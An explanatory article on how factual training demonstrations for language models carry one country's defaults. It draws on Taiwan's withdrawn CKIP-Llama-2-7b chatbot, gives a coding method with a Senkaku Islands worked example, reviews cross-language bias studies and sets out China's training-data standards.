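# National framing in factual training examples for language models

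## How a correct answer can carry one country's viewpoint

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers teach it to answer questions partly through demonstrations, which are example prompts paired with the answers the model should learn to give. The answer in a factual demonstration should state facts without opinion. Such an answer can be entirely accurate and still adopt one country's standpoint, defaults or official vocabulary. This is national framing. Framing in general means selecting, naming and emphasising facts in a way that favours one reading of them.

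On Friday 6 October 2023, Taiwan's national academy, Academia Sinica, put a test version of a Chinese-language chatbot online. The chatbot, CKIP-Llama-2-7b, was named after the academy's Chinese Knowledge and Information Processing laboratory and Llama 2, an openly released model from the American company Meta. By Monday the academy had taken it down. Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023) reports that members of the public had asked the chatbot simple civic questions and received the answers of the People's Republic of China (PRC).

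| Question | The chatbot's answer | Answer in Taiwan at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the national leader? | Xi Jinping | Tsai Ing-wen |
| When is National Day? | 1 October | 10 October |
| What is the national anthem? | "The March of the Volunteers" | "The Three Principles of the People" |
| Who created you? | Fudan University's language laboratory and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Academia Sinica |

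When asked its nationality, the chatbot answered "Chinese", an identity that most people in Taiwan do not share. It reportedly referred to the PRC's constitution when asked about "the constitution".

According to *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023), Academia Sinica played down the chatbot, calling it a partial result of individual researchers' work and not an official product. Its purpose was to improve Llama 2's handling of traditional Chinese characters, which Taiwan kept when the PRC began simplifying its script in 1956. The researcher in charge said that the chatbot was not designed for questions about the anthem, the national day and the constitution, and that generative AI is prone to "hallucinations", or fluent but made-up statements. The academy's president, James Liao, said the researcher had wanted to move fast and had simply converted data from simplified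 into traditional characters. A Taipei Times editorial (2023) reports that the academy blamed the Chinese datasets for the answers and promised a task force to prevent a repeat.

These two explanations are hard to reconcile. A model hallucinates when it produces something its training data do not support. "1 October" is the right answer to a question about the PRC, and the model most likely reproduced it from its training data. Calling the answer a hallucination wrongly attributes it to the model's unreliability instead of to the data.

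### The datasets at their source

The academy listed three kinds of training text: Wikipedia in traditional Chinese, abstracts of Taiwanese academic theses, and material from the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist (COIG) project. A 2024 article by Global Voices instead named two datasets, "COIG-CP" and dolly-15K, and described both as mainland Chinese, which is correct for only one of them.

"COIG-CP" is evidently a slip for COIG-PC, a collection of more than 3,000 language tasks published by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). According to BAAI's public description, *COIG Prompt Collection*, the core of the dataset came from stardust.ai, a Beijing company that gathered the data from the internet. Contributors came from over twenty universities, including Waterloo in Canada and Sheffield in Britain, but the dataset clearly originated in mainland China. In the terms of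 use, which anyone converting the data should have read, BAAI warns that it does not vouch for the content as true, accurate or undisputed, and it leaves the screening to the user.

The parent project screened some of its data. *Chinese Open Instruction Generalist* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes around 200,000 samples. About 68,000 are translations of English instructions, about 63,500 come from Chinese school entrance and civil service examinations, with politics and history among the main subjects, and 19,470 are specific to users in China. For a smaller set on values shared across the Chinese-speaking world, the team picked 50 seed examples by hand and excluded political propaganda, religious beliefs and anything related to disputed claims. The paper describes no such filter for the examination questions, and one might not have helped. In an examination written for pupils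 in China, the date of the national day is neither propaganda nor disputed, so a conscientious reviewer would let it through.

Dolly is another matter. The American company Databricks published databricks-dolly-15k under its own account, in English, and its employees wrote the roughly 15,000 records. Zhang and colleagues themselves list Dolly among the English datasets. Global Voices is also alone in reporting that the Taiwanese researcher used it; the academy's statement, as Ting and Chung relate it, does not mention Dolly. If the researcher did use it, someone must first have translated it into Chinese, and a translation in simplified characters would explain how an American dataset acquired a Chinese label. (Translation is only one of the routes by which foreign text enters a dataset.)

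Someone who classifies Dolly as "mainland Chinese" will look for Beijing's defaults in it and overlook those of an American software company. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, was frank about the sample's limits, describing a pool of close to 5,000 employees in 40 countries, mostly male, with "very few doctors, very few musicians". Forty countries is a wide spread for a dataset of this size, but sharing an employer and a working language makes the employees less varied.

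### A fact with the country left out

The sentence "The national day is 1 October" is true in Beijing but false in Taipei, because "the" presupposes a country without naming it. "The national day of the People's Republic of China is 1 October" is true everywhere. Readers of the short version have to supply the country themselves, and those who live in the country the writer had in mind will do so without noticing.

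A question can also leave the country unstated. In the Global Voices account, users asked "Who is our country's leader?" A person who hears "our" knows who is speaking and where, but a model receives only the text. Unless the conversation indicates which country the user means, the model gives the answer that its training has made most probable.

The COIG-PC data format also has no dedicated field for the country in which an answer is correct. Each record has seven fields: instruction, input, expected output, data split, task type, subject domain and a field for anything else. The sample record on BAAI's page has the domain label "general", and a question about the national day could easily receive the same label.

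Converting simplified characters to traditional ones doesn't remove the national viewpoint. It changes 国庆 (National Day) to 國慶 but keeps the date. A reader in Taipei then sees another country's date in the local script, so the answer looks more local than it is. Script also doesn't reliably indicate the country. Hong Kong uses traditional characters and celebrates National Day on 1 October, while Singapore uses simplified characters and celebrates on 9 August.

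A month after the withdrawal of CKIP-Llama-2-7b, Ou and Chin (2023), in *China data slowing Taiwan's AI efforts*, reported that, according to Eric Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Artificial Intelligence Association, researchers keep Chinese influence out of their models either by converting simplified characters or by excluding material from China. But CKIP-Llama-2-7b is a fairly direct counterexample to the claim that conversion works. Huang acknowledged that exclusion may leave too little data, which makes a model less versatile and more likely to make things up.

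Ordinary fact-checking does not solve the problem either. A checker in Beijing will pass the sentence and a checker in Taipei will reject it, and each will be right. An accuracy score for this kind of statement means little unless someone records which country the checker judged it for.

### How training gives a model its defaults

Developers train a chatbot in stages, each starting from the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that the previous stage produced. 2025 lecture slides from National Taiwan University present every stage as the same task, continuing a text, with different training data.

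In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, on the order of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for recent models. People intervene little in choosing this text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "When is the national day?", it may well continue with another quiz question.

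Next comes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, here a set of demonstrations. Earlier slides from National Taiwan University use the prompt "Who are you?": the model learns to produce "I" after the prompt, then "am" after "I", and so on through the answer. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the parameters to reduce

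loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability the model gives to each token, given everything before it. The loss falls as the model comes to expect the demonstrated answer. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true, let alone for where it is true.

In preference training, people or another model compare candidate answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the preferred kind. People no longer write the answers at this stage. All training after pretraining is called post-training, and it turns the base model into a chat model.

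Demonstrations are a tiny share of all this text, yet they strongly affect how the model talks. According to the university's slides, a small amount of data is enough because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters and ends not far from them. The base model has already learned the language and most of the facts, so the demonstrations mainly train it to favor, among the many continuations it could already plausibly produce, those that sound like an assistant's reply.

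Several early projects support this. Databricks' *Hello Dolly* (2023) reports that a Stanford team tuned Meta's first LLaMA model on about 50,000 questions and answers, after which it interacted much like ChatGPT. Databricks later tuned an older open model on 15,000 records of its own. Its software page, *Dolly*, reports that the tuned model followed instructions surprisingly well, in a way its base model did not. *COIG-CQIA*, which presents another Chinese instruction set, states that a small amount of high-quality data is enough to teach a model how people interact, citing LIMA, a 2023 experiment that used only 1,000 demonstrations.

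These results all concern whether a model replies, follows an instruction and keeps to the point. None of them measured which country a model assumes, so the idea that the same mechanism sets national defaults is an inference, though a natural one. A base model's training data mentions many countries' national days. If "the national day" or "our country" refers to the same country in every demonstration that uses the phrase, fine-tuning reinforces that reading along with the polite tone and the full sentences.

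The Taiwanese case is consistent with this inference but doesn't prove it. Much of the text on the academy's list was Taiwanese or at least in traditional characters, and COIG was the list's only source of demonstrations. The chatbot's claim that two Shanghai institutions jointly developed it also supports the inference, because ordinary web pages seldom contain such first-person statements. The answer reads like a demonstration that was written for another chatbot and never removed.

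Lee Yuh-jye, a research fellow at Academia Sinica, instead told Ou and Chin that the problem came from web content from China, which had entered the chatbot's training through Llama 2. Radio Free Asia adds that the chatbot drew partly on a second model, Atom-7B. Its developers, Llama中文社区, describe it in *Atom-7B* as Llama 2 with further pretraining on Chinese text, including web pages, encyclopaedias, books and news. If so, the PRC's defaults may already have been strong before the laboratory added any demonstrations. None of these accounts traces an answer to a particular record, and the academy removed the download links along with the test page, so the public evidence does not show how much each training stage contributed.

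Taiwan has since begun to collect more text of its own. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Partners with Academia Sinica to Release High-Quality Research Corpora* puts the national training corpus, launched at the end of 2025, at over 1.2 billion tokens. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the 15 trillion in the university's slides, though ample for fine-tuning. The ministry wants part of the collection to supplement models' understanding of "Taiwan's historical perspectives". This is a sensible aim for a chatbot that serves Taiwan, but a developer who needs one dataset for Taipei, Singapore and Hong Kong would replace one national default with another by using this corpus.

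### False statements, refusals, opinions and framing

Complaints about a model's national bias often run together four different things. CKIP-Llama-2-7b supplied clear examples of some of them.

The chatbot's statement that it came from Fudan University and a Shanghai laboratory was false in every country, and anyone with access to the facts could correct it. The Taipei Times editorial similarly treats factual errors as a problem common to all chatbots, separate from a poor fit with local conditions.

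A refusal, in which the model declines, changes the subject or returns nothing, gives no information to check. Sometimes the reason is a law or company policy that restricts the topic. Refusals are fairly easy to count, but it isn't always clear whether a response is one. Global Times' *Taiwan ‘self-developed’ AI language model says ‘the island belongs to China’* (2023), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that by 10 am on the Monday the chatbot had stopped answering questions about its maker and nationality. This may have been a block on the topic, or the service may have been going offline.

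An openly political answer is easy to recognise. When the newspaper's reporters asked whether Taiwan belongs to China, the chatbot answered "yes". It stated this as fact, but a reader who knows of the well-known dispute over sovereignty can see at once which government the answer favours. A reviewer told to remove political positions from a dataset would probably catch it.

Framing is harder to catch when the statement is correct. "The national day is 1 October" contains no opinion and is correct for the country its writer had in mind, but it doesn't name that country. Framing can also be subtler, as in the press coverage of the chatbot. Global Times writes of "the island of Taiwan" and "the Taiwan side", and puts "self-developed" in quotation marks. Radio Free Asia, which the United States government funds, writes of "the democratic island of Taiwan" and of a program "spouting Chinese government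 propaganda". The two outlets agree on most of the events: the academy released a chatbot, it gave these answers, and the academy withdrew it. A fact-checker could confirm those events in either article without changing the vocabulary.

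## How to read a single example for national framing

Differences like those between the two articles come from what *Framing* (Entman, 1993) calls selection and salience. A writer selects some aspects of reality and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it.

Entman's best-known illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they told one group that a programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average outcome. When they told another group that 400 people would die under that programme, which was equally true, only 22% chose it. Entman also warned that a frame in a text may not affect its readers. The same caution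 applies to models, so a reader can identify the framing in a demonstration but needs an experiment to find out how it affects a model.

Social scientists traditionally annotated framing by hand, with a separate list of frames for each issue. *The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015) applied one general scheme to several issues. Nineteen undergraduates at an American university read thousands of articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage from 13 US newspapers, highlighted passages and assigned them to 15 dimensions, such as economics, morality and security. The scheme has its own national default, because the annotators marked articles about foreign countries as irrelevant and one dimension covers the reputation and foreign policy of the United States. Someone looking for national framing needs other categories but can keep the method, which is to highlight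 exact words, follow a written codebook and have a second person annotate the same text independently.

### Seven places to look

The coder first notes what the prompt reveals about the user's country, such as its language, script, place names or currency, and sets aside false statements, refusals and open opinions. Then, for each suspicious phrase in the question or the answer, the coder writes down four things:

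1. the exact words;
2. which of the seven kinds of choice below they involve;
3. the country whose usage they match;
4. what a writer in another country concerned would probably have put.

If no alternative comes to mind, either the phrase isn't framing or the coder shares its default.

Unstated defaults are the easiest to find. The coder asks which country is meant wherever "our", "the", "national", "domestic" or "foreign" appears. "The constitution guarantees free speech" does not name a country, and neither does "summer begins in June", which is wrong in Australia.

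Names of places, wars and peoples often come from one side. "The Vietnam War" is the American name for what the Vietnamese call the Resistance War against America. "First Nations" is a Canadian term, and "Native Americans" is a US one. A name still counts as national framing when it is the standard one in English. Entman, citing the sociologist William Gamson, notes that once a term is standard, anyone who uses another may lose credibility or confuse the audience. Coders are therefore most likely to overlook the standard name.

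The subject of the verb also matters. "Britain handed Hong Kong over to China in 1997" and "China resumed the exercise of sovereignty over Hong Kong in 1997" describe the same event. The British version makes Britain the giver, while the Chinese version implies that sovereignty had been China's all along.

National framing also depends on which facts a writer includes or omits. "Guglielmo Marconi invented the radio" leaves out Alexander Popov, whom Russia honours every year on Radio Day. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put questions about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries to eleven models. Only 4.6% of some 76,000 answers presented one claimant as settled fact and left out every rival, but another 34.9% named a main claimant while mentioning a rival or a dispute. A coder should therefore check which claimant appears in the main clause and which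 appears in a subordinate clause, such as one beginning with "although".

A statistic can depend on where a border is drawn. Russia's statistical office includes Crimea in its population figure for Russia, while the United Nations excludes it. A writer who gives either figure without its source has taken a position on Crimea, perhaps without knowing it.

Everyday advice often relies on assumptions about a particular country's laws and institutions. For example, "An employer can dismiss an employee at any time without giving a reason" is roughly right in most of the United States but wrong in Germany.

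The choice of question is the hardest part to judge from one example. "Why does Argentina claim the Falkland Islands?" is a fair question, but it treats Argentina's claim as the one that needs explaining. The coder can't tell from this example whether the dataset also asks why Britain claims them, so they note what the question assumes and count the questions about each claim later.

### A worked example: "Who owns the Senkaku Islands?"

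The Senkaku Islands are eight uninhabited islets in the East China Sea. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senkaku (Diaoyu/Diaoyutai) Islands Dispute* (2013), written for the US Congress, Japan administers them, while China and Taiwan contest its claim to sovereignty.

The question already contains three framing choices. "Senkaku" is the Japanese name. "Owns" can mean sovereignty, day-to-day control or a property title, and Japan's government announced in 2012 that it was buying three of the islands. "Who" suggests that the answer should be a single name.

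The three official answers below condense the governments' own publications. For Japan, the sources are a Ministry of Foreign Affairs page, *Japanese Territory*, and a fact sheet from the same ministry. For China, the source is the State Council Information Office's white paper *Diaoyu Dao, an Inherent Territory of China* (2012). For Taiwan, the sources are a foreign ministry leaflet, *The East China Sea Peace Initiative*, and the Presidential Office's *Presidential Office Issues Four-point Statement on Sinking of Taiwan Sports Fishing Boat* (2008).

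> *Japanese position.* The Senkaku Islands are an inherent part of the territory of Japan and lie in Ishigaki City, Okinawa Prefecture. Japan incorporated them in 1895, after surveys had found no sign of Chinese control. China and Taiwan first claimed them in 1971, after the discovery of possible oil reserves.

> *Chinese position.* Diaoyu Dao and its affiliated islands are China's inherent territory. Chinese seafarers had discovered and named them by the early fifteenth century. Japan grabbed them in 1895, during the Sino-Japanese War, and had to return them under the Allied declarations of 1943 and 1945.

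> *Taiwanese position.* The Diaoyutai Islands, an inherent part of the Republic of China (Taiwan), belong to Toucheng Township, Yilan County. Japan secretly annexed them in 1895. From 1945 to 1971 the United States administered them, not Japan.

> *Attributed answer.* Japan administers the islands, calls them the Senkaku Islands, and regards them as its territory. The People's Republic of China calls them Diaoyu Dao, Taiwan calls them the Diaoyutai Islands, and both also claim them. Japan's government says there is no question of sovereignty to resolve.

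| Choice | Japanese position | Chinese position | Taiwanese position | Attributed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Senkaku | Diaoyu Dao | Diaoyutai | All three, Japan's first |
| Unstated default | Japan's view of its own title | China's view of its own title | Taiwan's view of its own title | English-language names for the claimants |
| Subject and verb for 1895 | Japan "incorporated" | Japan "grabbed" | Japan "secretly annexed" | None |
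| Fact used against a rival | Claims followed the oil | Japan acted during a war | Japan did not administer the islands for 26 years | None |
| Evidence | Japanese surveys | Chinese voyage records, Allied declarations | Period of US administration | Present control and stated claims |
| Institution | Ishigaki City | Wartime declarations as binding law | Toucheng Township | "Administers" as distinct from "owns" |
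| Left out | Earlier Chinese records, the war | Japan's present administration | Japan's present administration, Beijing's claim | All history before the present |

All three governments are emphatic and use the word "inherent". Japan's ministry writes that "there is no doubt", and a spokeswoman for Taiwan's foreign ministry spoke of "an indisputable fact" in July 2022, according to the Taipei Times. An editor who deleted only the emphatic words would leave most of the framing in place, because it is in the names, verbs and dates.

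Verbs have the same effect in much shorter texts. On 9 November 2026 the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published *China Coast Guard patrols waters around Diaoyu Dao* (2026). That afternoon the Japanese website Nippon.com ran the headline *4 Chinese Coast Guard Ships Enter Japanese Waters* (2026). Both headlines have the Chinese coast guard as their subject, and the ships are very probably the same, but "patrols" suggests that they are in their own country's waters and "enter" that they are in another's. Later that month, Xinhua's *China Coast Guard expels Japanese boat intruding into waters of Diaoyu Dao* (2026) described a Japanese fishing boat as the intruder.

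### The swap test and the informed-reader test

In the swap test, the coder exchanges the countries' roles and asks whether the writer would still phrase the answer that way. Japan's position is that the rival claims began in 1971, and it mentions oil, which hints at a motive. The equivalent sentence about Japan would be "Japan first claimed the islands in 1895, when it was winning a war against China". A writer who would include only one of these statements is favouring a side, even though both have a factual basis.

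A reader can also check an example against a similar dispute with the roles reversed. South Korea controls the islets that it calls Dokdo and Japan claims as Takeshima. Someone who writes that the Senkakus are Japanese because Japan controls them should be willing to write that Dokdo is South Korean for the same reason.

Just swapping the country names does not work as well. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) gave four models neutral descriptions of historical events, each with two national viewpoints, and asked which was correct. For events involving the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini rejected both viewpoints in 7.1% of its answers when the country labels were right and in 42.9% when they were swapped. For Llama 4 Maverick, the share rose from 26.2% to 76.2%. A viewpoint attached to the wrong country is often just false, so rejecting it reveals little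 about framing. The coder should keep the sentence's pattern and fill in facts that are true of the other country.

An example passes the informed-reader test if a knowledgeable reader from each side would accept every sentence as true. "The disputed Senkaku Islands" fails for a reader in Tokyo because Japan's government recognises no dispute, while Taiwan insists in its leaflet that there is one. The attributed answer leaves out "disputed" and reports Japan's denial instead.

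It would be less acceptable to a reader in Beijing. The white paper puts Japan's "power of administration" in quotation marks and calls the American transfer of it illegal. A Chinese reader might accept "Japan administers the islands" as a description but not as a statement of Japan's rights. Even the description could become contentious, because the Congressional Research Service's *The Senkakus (Diaoyu/Diaoyutai) Dispute*, a later edition of its report, notes that many observers see China's patrols as an attempt to demonstrate some administrative control of its own. The same Chinese reader would object to listing Taiwan as a separate claimant, since the white paper writes of "China's Taiwan Island". The wording "the authorities in Beijing and Taipei" might satisfy both readers.

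Readers can also accept every sentence and still find the answer unfair because of what it omits, so the coder should ask each reader which missing fact they would add first. Here, the Chinese and Taiwanese readers would probably both name the war of 1894–95.

The attributed answer is also a frame. It puts present control before history, it is in English, and one name has to come first. Card and colleagues likewise treat framing as a feature of even seemingly neutral language. But that doesn't make all wordings equally slanted. A writer can avoid "grabbed" and "inherent". Where a choice is unavoidable, the writer can state it ("which Japan calls the Senkaku Islands") or give a reason for it (Japan comes first because it administers the islands).

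Attribution has to apply to all sides. "The islands are Japanese, although China claims them" attributes only the Chinese view. Entman similarly argues that journalists can scatter opposing facts through a report without challenging its dominant frame. A writer also shouldn't attribute facts that nobody contests. All sides agree that Japan's cabinet acted in January 1895, and adding "Japan says" would make the date look doubtful.

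### The same question in different languages

A dataset may contain the Senkaku question in Japanese and in Chinese, with opposite answers. A coder who reads only one version will miss the contradiction.

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, tested models for this kind of inconsistency. Their BorderLines dataset covers 251 disputed territories, taken from a Wikipedia list, and asks of each whether it is a territory of one claimant or another. It puts the question in the claimants' languages and in English, 49 languages in all. For the 161 territories with a known controlling country, the team compared how often a model named that country when asked in its own language (C) and in the other claimants' languages (N):

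bias = (C − N) / N

A model that gives the same answer in every language scores 0. For a March 2023 version of GPT-4, C was 76.9% and N was 63.2%, so the bias was (76.9 − 63.2) / 63.2, or about 22%. GPT-4 chose Russia for Crimea when asked in Russian and Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian, but it chose Israel for the Golan Heights in both Hebrew and Arabic.

A supposedly neutral persona can reduce average bias but make individual answers worse. Telling GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper lowered its overall bias to about 10%, and it then chose Ukraine in both languages. But its answers on the Golan Heights and Taiwan, which had been consistent across languages, no longer were.

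BorderLines measures only part of what a coder looks for. Its questions require one country as the answer, so a model gets no credit for distinguishing who administers a territory from who claims it. For GPT-4, BorderLines extracted the chosen claimant from each response and examined the surrounding qualifications only in a few case studies.

In a follow-up, *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave models Wikipedia passages to read before answering. The bias of one model, Command-R, fell from 28.7% without passages to 12.2% with passages in the language of the question, and to 5.9% with passages in several relevant languages. Giving the model several countries' accounts therefore helped more than giving it one, at least for consistency.

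Guey and colleagues found the language effect in much newer models, which they tested in June 2026. The models named Popov in 85% of answers to Russian questions about the radio, 37 percentage points more often than in other languages. Alexander Graham Bell and other dominant English-speaking claimants appeared in nearly every answer, whatever the language. Comparing answers across languages can therefore reveal a Russian default, which changes with the language, but not an American default that a model has adopted in every language.

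### Measuring whether two annotators agree

Suppose two annotators read the same 20 demonstrations and decide whether each contains a one-sided name. The numbers are invented.

| | Annotator B: yes | Annotator B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: yes | 6 | 3 |
| Annotator A: no | 1 | 10 |

They agree on 16 of 20, or 0.80. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. A says yes to 9 of 20 (0.45) and B to 7 of 20 (0.35), so two people answering at random at those rates would agree with probability

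0.45 × 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.65 = 0.515

Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the annotators achieved:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With more than two annotators, Krippendorff's alpha can be used to measure agreement in a similar way.

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high if the category is rare. For example, two annotators might label 20 demonstrations, with both saying yes to one, each alone saying yes to one more, and both saying no to the other 17. They agree on 90%, but chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. Guey and colleagues had this problem with two model judges, which agreed on 97.0% of answers about whether a response erased all rivals, with a kappa of only 0.60. It is best to report raw agreement, kappa and the counts together.

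Narrow questions should produce better agreement than broad ones. In the follow-up to BorderLines, people and GPT-4o labelled which claimant a Wikipedia passage supported, and their labels often differed. Li and colleagues attributed this to the subjectivity of the task. A question such as "Does the answer use only one claimant's name for the territory?" leaves less room for interpretation. Agreement on the exact boundaries of a passage is also a poor target. When Card and colleagues compared the passages their annotators had highlighted, average alpha was between 0.08 and 0.23. A separate kappa for each of the seven places is more useful and also provides a standard for judging an automatic classifier.

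Card and colleagues regard some disagreement as information about how different audiences read a text, and this matters even more for national framing. Two annotators from Tokyo may agree that "the Senkaku Islands" is just the name of the place, so at least one annotator should come from another country concerned. The first examples to examine are those on which the Tokyo pair agree with each other but not with a colleague in Taipei.

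## What governments require of training data and model answers

A company that offers a chatbot to the public has to settle on an answer even when its annotators disagree, for example about the name of an island, and in some countries the wording of that answer has legal consequences. China regulates both the training data and the answers. The United States federal government sets conditions for the models it buys, and the European Union relies mostly on documentation. None of the three has a rule against national framing as such, but China's rules protect its own national image, which makes some framings safer for a company than others.

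### Which Chinese rules are binding

The binding rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven government bodies issued them jointly, and they took effect on 15 August that year. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A university or company that develops a model but doesn't offer it to the public there is exempt.

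Article 4 prohibits content that harms "the nation's image", incites separatism or undermines national unity. Article 7 requires providers to take effective measures to improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data. Under Article 8, a provider that uses human annotators must write clear rules for them, train them and check samples of their work.

A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Inspectors can require the provider to explain where its training data came from and what rules its annotators followed. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, with criminal prosecution if the conduct is a crime. If a service breaks the rules from abroad, the authorities can order "technical measures", which presumably means blocking it.

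The Measures contain no numerical limits. Those are in three national standards, which China issued on 25 April 2025 and which took effect on 1 November 2025:

- GB/T 45654, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets basic safety requirements for public services (the "service standard" below).
- GB/T 45652, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), covers the collection, filtering and use of training data (the "training-data standard").
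- GB/T 45674, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), covers the people who write and label examples (the "annotation standard").

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so a company does not break the law just by departing from one. Departing from the service standard is still risky, because it is meant to support filing, testing and evaluation, and a company that has to file will want to meet the criteria its assessors use. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard, but its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubt that China can enforce the stricter measures, because its AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

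Provisions within a single standard also differ in strength. The main text has requirements ("shall") and recommendations ("should"), while the service standard's list of risks and its assessment methods are in appendices marked "for reference". For example, the limit on bad content in a data source is a requirement of a recommended standard, but the number of items to check by hand is only part of a suggested way of assessing compliance.

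| What the assessor checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model answers, by hand and by software | At least 1,000 questions for each method | At least 90% acceptable |
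| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

### What Chinese training data may contain

The 5% limit applies to "illegal and unhealthy" information, which the service standard defines by listing 29 risks. These risks fall into four groups: violations of socialist core values, discrimination, commercial violations and violations of other people's rights. The first group includes "harming the national image", in the same entry as endangering national security and national interests.

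Neither the Measures nor the service standard defines the national image. In their introduction to the State Administration for Market Regulation's draft annotation standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), CSET's translators write that the standard's idea of safety includes censoring content that presents China "in an unflattering light". This is their interpretation, but the structure of the list supports it. "False and harmful information" has its own entry, so a statement need not be false to harm the national image. An assessor could decide that an accurate answer about the famine of 1959–61 harms the national image.

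A data source can be a website's domain, a supplier or an entire open-source dataset. A dataset of 15,000 demonstrations, the size of Databricks' Dolly, therefore counts as one source, and the provider has to reject all of it if more than 750 records are unacceptable.

The standard requires providers to filter all training data with keywords, classifiers or people before using it, even if the source passed that check. Without filtering, a provider whose sources each had exactly 5% unacceptable content would probably fail the 96% check, because only 95% of the combined data would be acceptable.

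The training-data standard is stricter still for demonstrations. After filtering, fine-tuning data must contain no known safety risks. When an inspector finds an inaccurate answer in a batch of ordinary demonstrations, the annotators redo it. When the inspector finds illegal or unhealthy content, the company has to discard the batch. An annotation company thus has more to lose from a politically unacceptable sentence than from a wrong date, so it will probably choose the official wording when in doubt.

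A check of 4,000 items gives a fairly precise estimate of the overall pass rate. The standard error at 96% is

√(0.96 × 0.04 / 4,000) ≈ 0.0031

so about 95% of samples would fall within 0.6 percentage points of the true rate. But the check is poorly suited to finding framing on a particular subject. If 20 demonstrations out of 20,000 concern disputed islands, a random sample of 4,000 will contain about four of them. All four could take the same country's side without affecting the result, and even an attentive inspector might take them for a coincidence.

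### The mix of domestic and foreign sources

A provider that uses foreign training data must combine it "reasonably" with Chinese data, though neither standard gives a percentage. The training-data standard requires both kinds of data to appear in the same training batch, so a provider cannot train on foreign text first and add Chinese text later.

The Chinese word translated here as "foreign", *jingwai*, literally means outside the borders of mainland China, so it includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, as CSET's translators point out. Text from Taipei therefore counts as foreign when a company works out its mix of sources, but a model that describes Taiwan as a foreign country might be undermining national unity.

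Under the service standard's assessment method, a provider passes if it uses no foreign data or combines foreign data reasonably with domestic data, so a dataset made entirely in mainland China passes and one made entirely elsewhere fails. The assessor checks only where the data came from, although either dataset could have a strong national default.

Providers also need several sources for each language and each type of data. The training-data standard requires every source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type. "Source" here more plausibly means a kind of source, such as websites, organisations or users, which is how the assessment section uses it. If each website counted as a separate source, no language could have more than 100 of them, which would rule out most large web collections. Two mainland publishers could satisfy the requirement for several sources while using the same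 official vocabulary throughout.

The provider has to check that the meaning of translated or converted text is as safe as it was before conversion. This guarantees little about national framing. For Academia Sinica's chatbot, converting simplified characters to traditional ones preserved the meaning of "The national day is 1 October", which is true of China but not of Taiwan, where the chatbot was developed.

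Some of the record-keeping rules would be useful in any country. The provider must label each sample with the web address of the page it came from, or with the name and supplier of the dataset. For training text that another AI system wrote, the records must include the system's provider and version, the date and an identifier for the data. Someone who finds a suspicious demonstration could then trace it to its source. The rules do not require a field for the country in which an answer is correct.

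### How annotators should write factual answers

Factual demonstrations fall under what the Chinese standards call functional annotation, which teaches a model to perform tasks, as distinct from safety annotation, which teaches it to respond safely. The rules for functional annotation must guide people to produce authentic, accurate, objective and diverse data. In the annotation standard, accuracy explicitly includes geographical information and historical events. Governments often disagree about both, and the standard does not specify which authority decides when they do.

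It does provide a procedure for disagreements within the company. If annotators give different answers, an arbitrator makes the final decision and records it. This makes the dataset consistent but hides that informed people disagreed. A developer who wants to study national framing should keep the original answers along with the arbitrator's.

Another rule, that reviewers have to look for prompts that lack key information or whose intention is unclear, would help with unstated defaults. "When is the national day?" is such a prompt because it doesn't name a country, though a reviewer in Beijing may well not notice the omission.

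The standard includes a sample demonstration in which a user planning a trip to Beijing asks for an introduction to the city. The answer begins with the facts that Beijing is China's capital, lies on the north-western edge of the North China Plain and is a centre of politics, culture and transport. It then calls the city "one of the important symbols of the Chinese nation", praises China's "excellent traditional culture" and recommends Beijing to visitors from around the world who want to feel China's charm.

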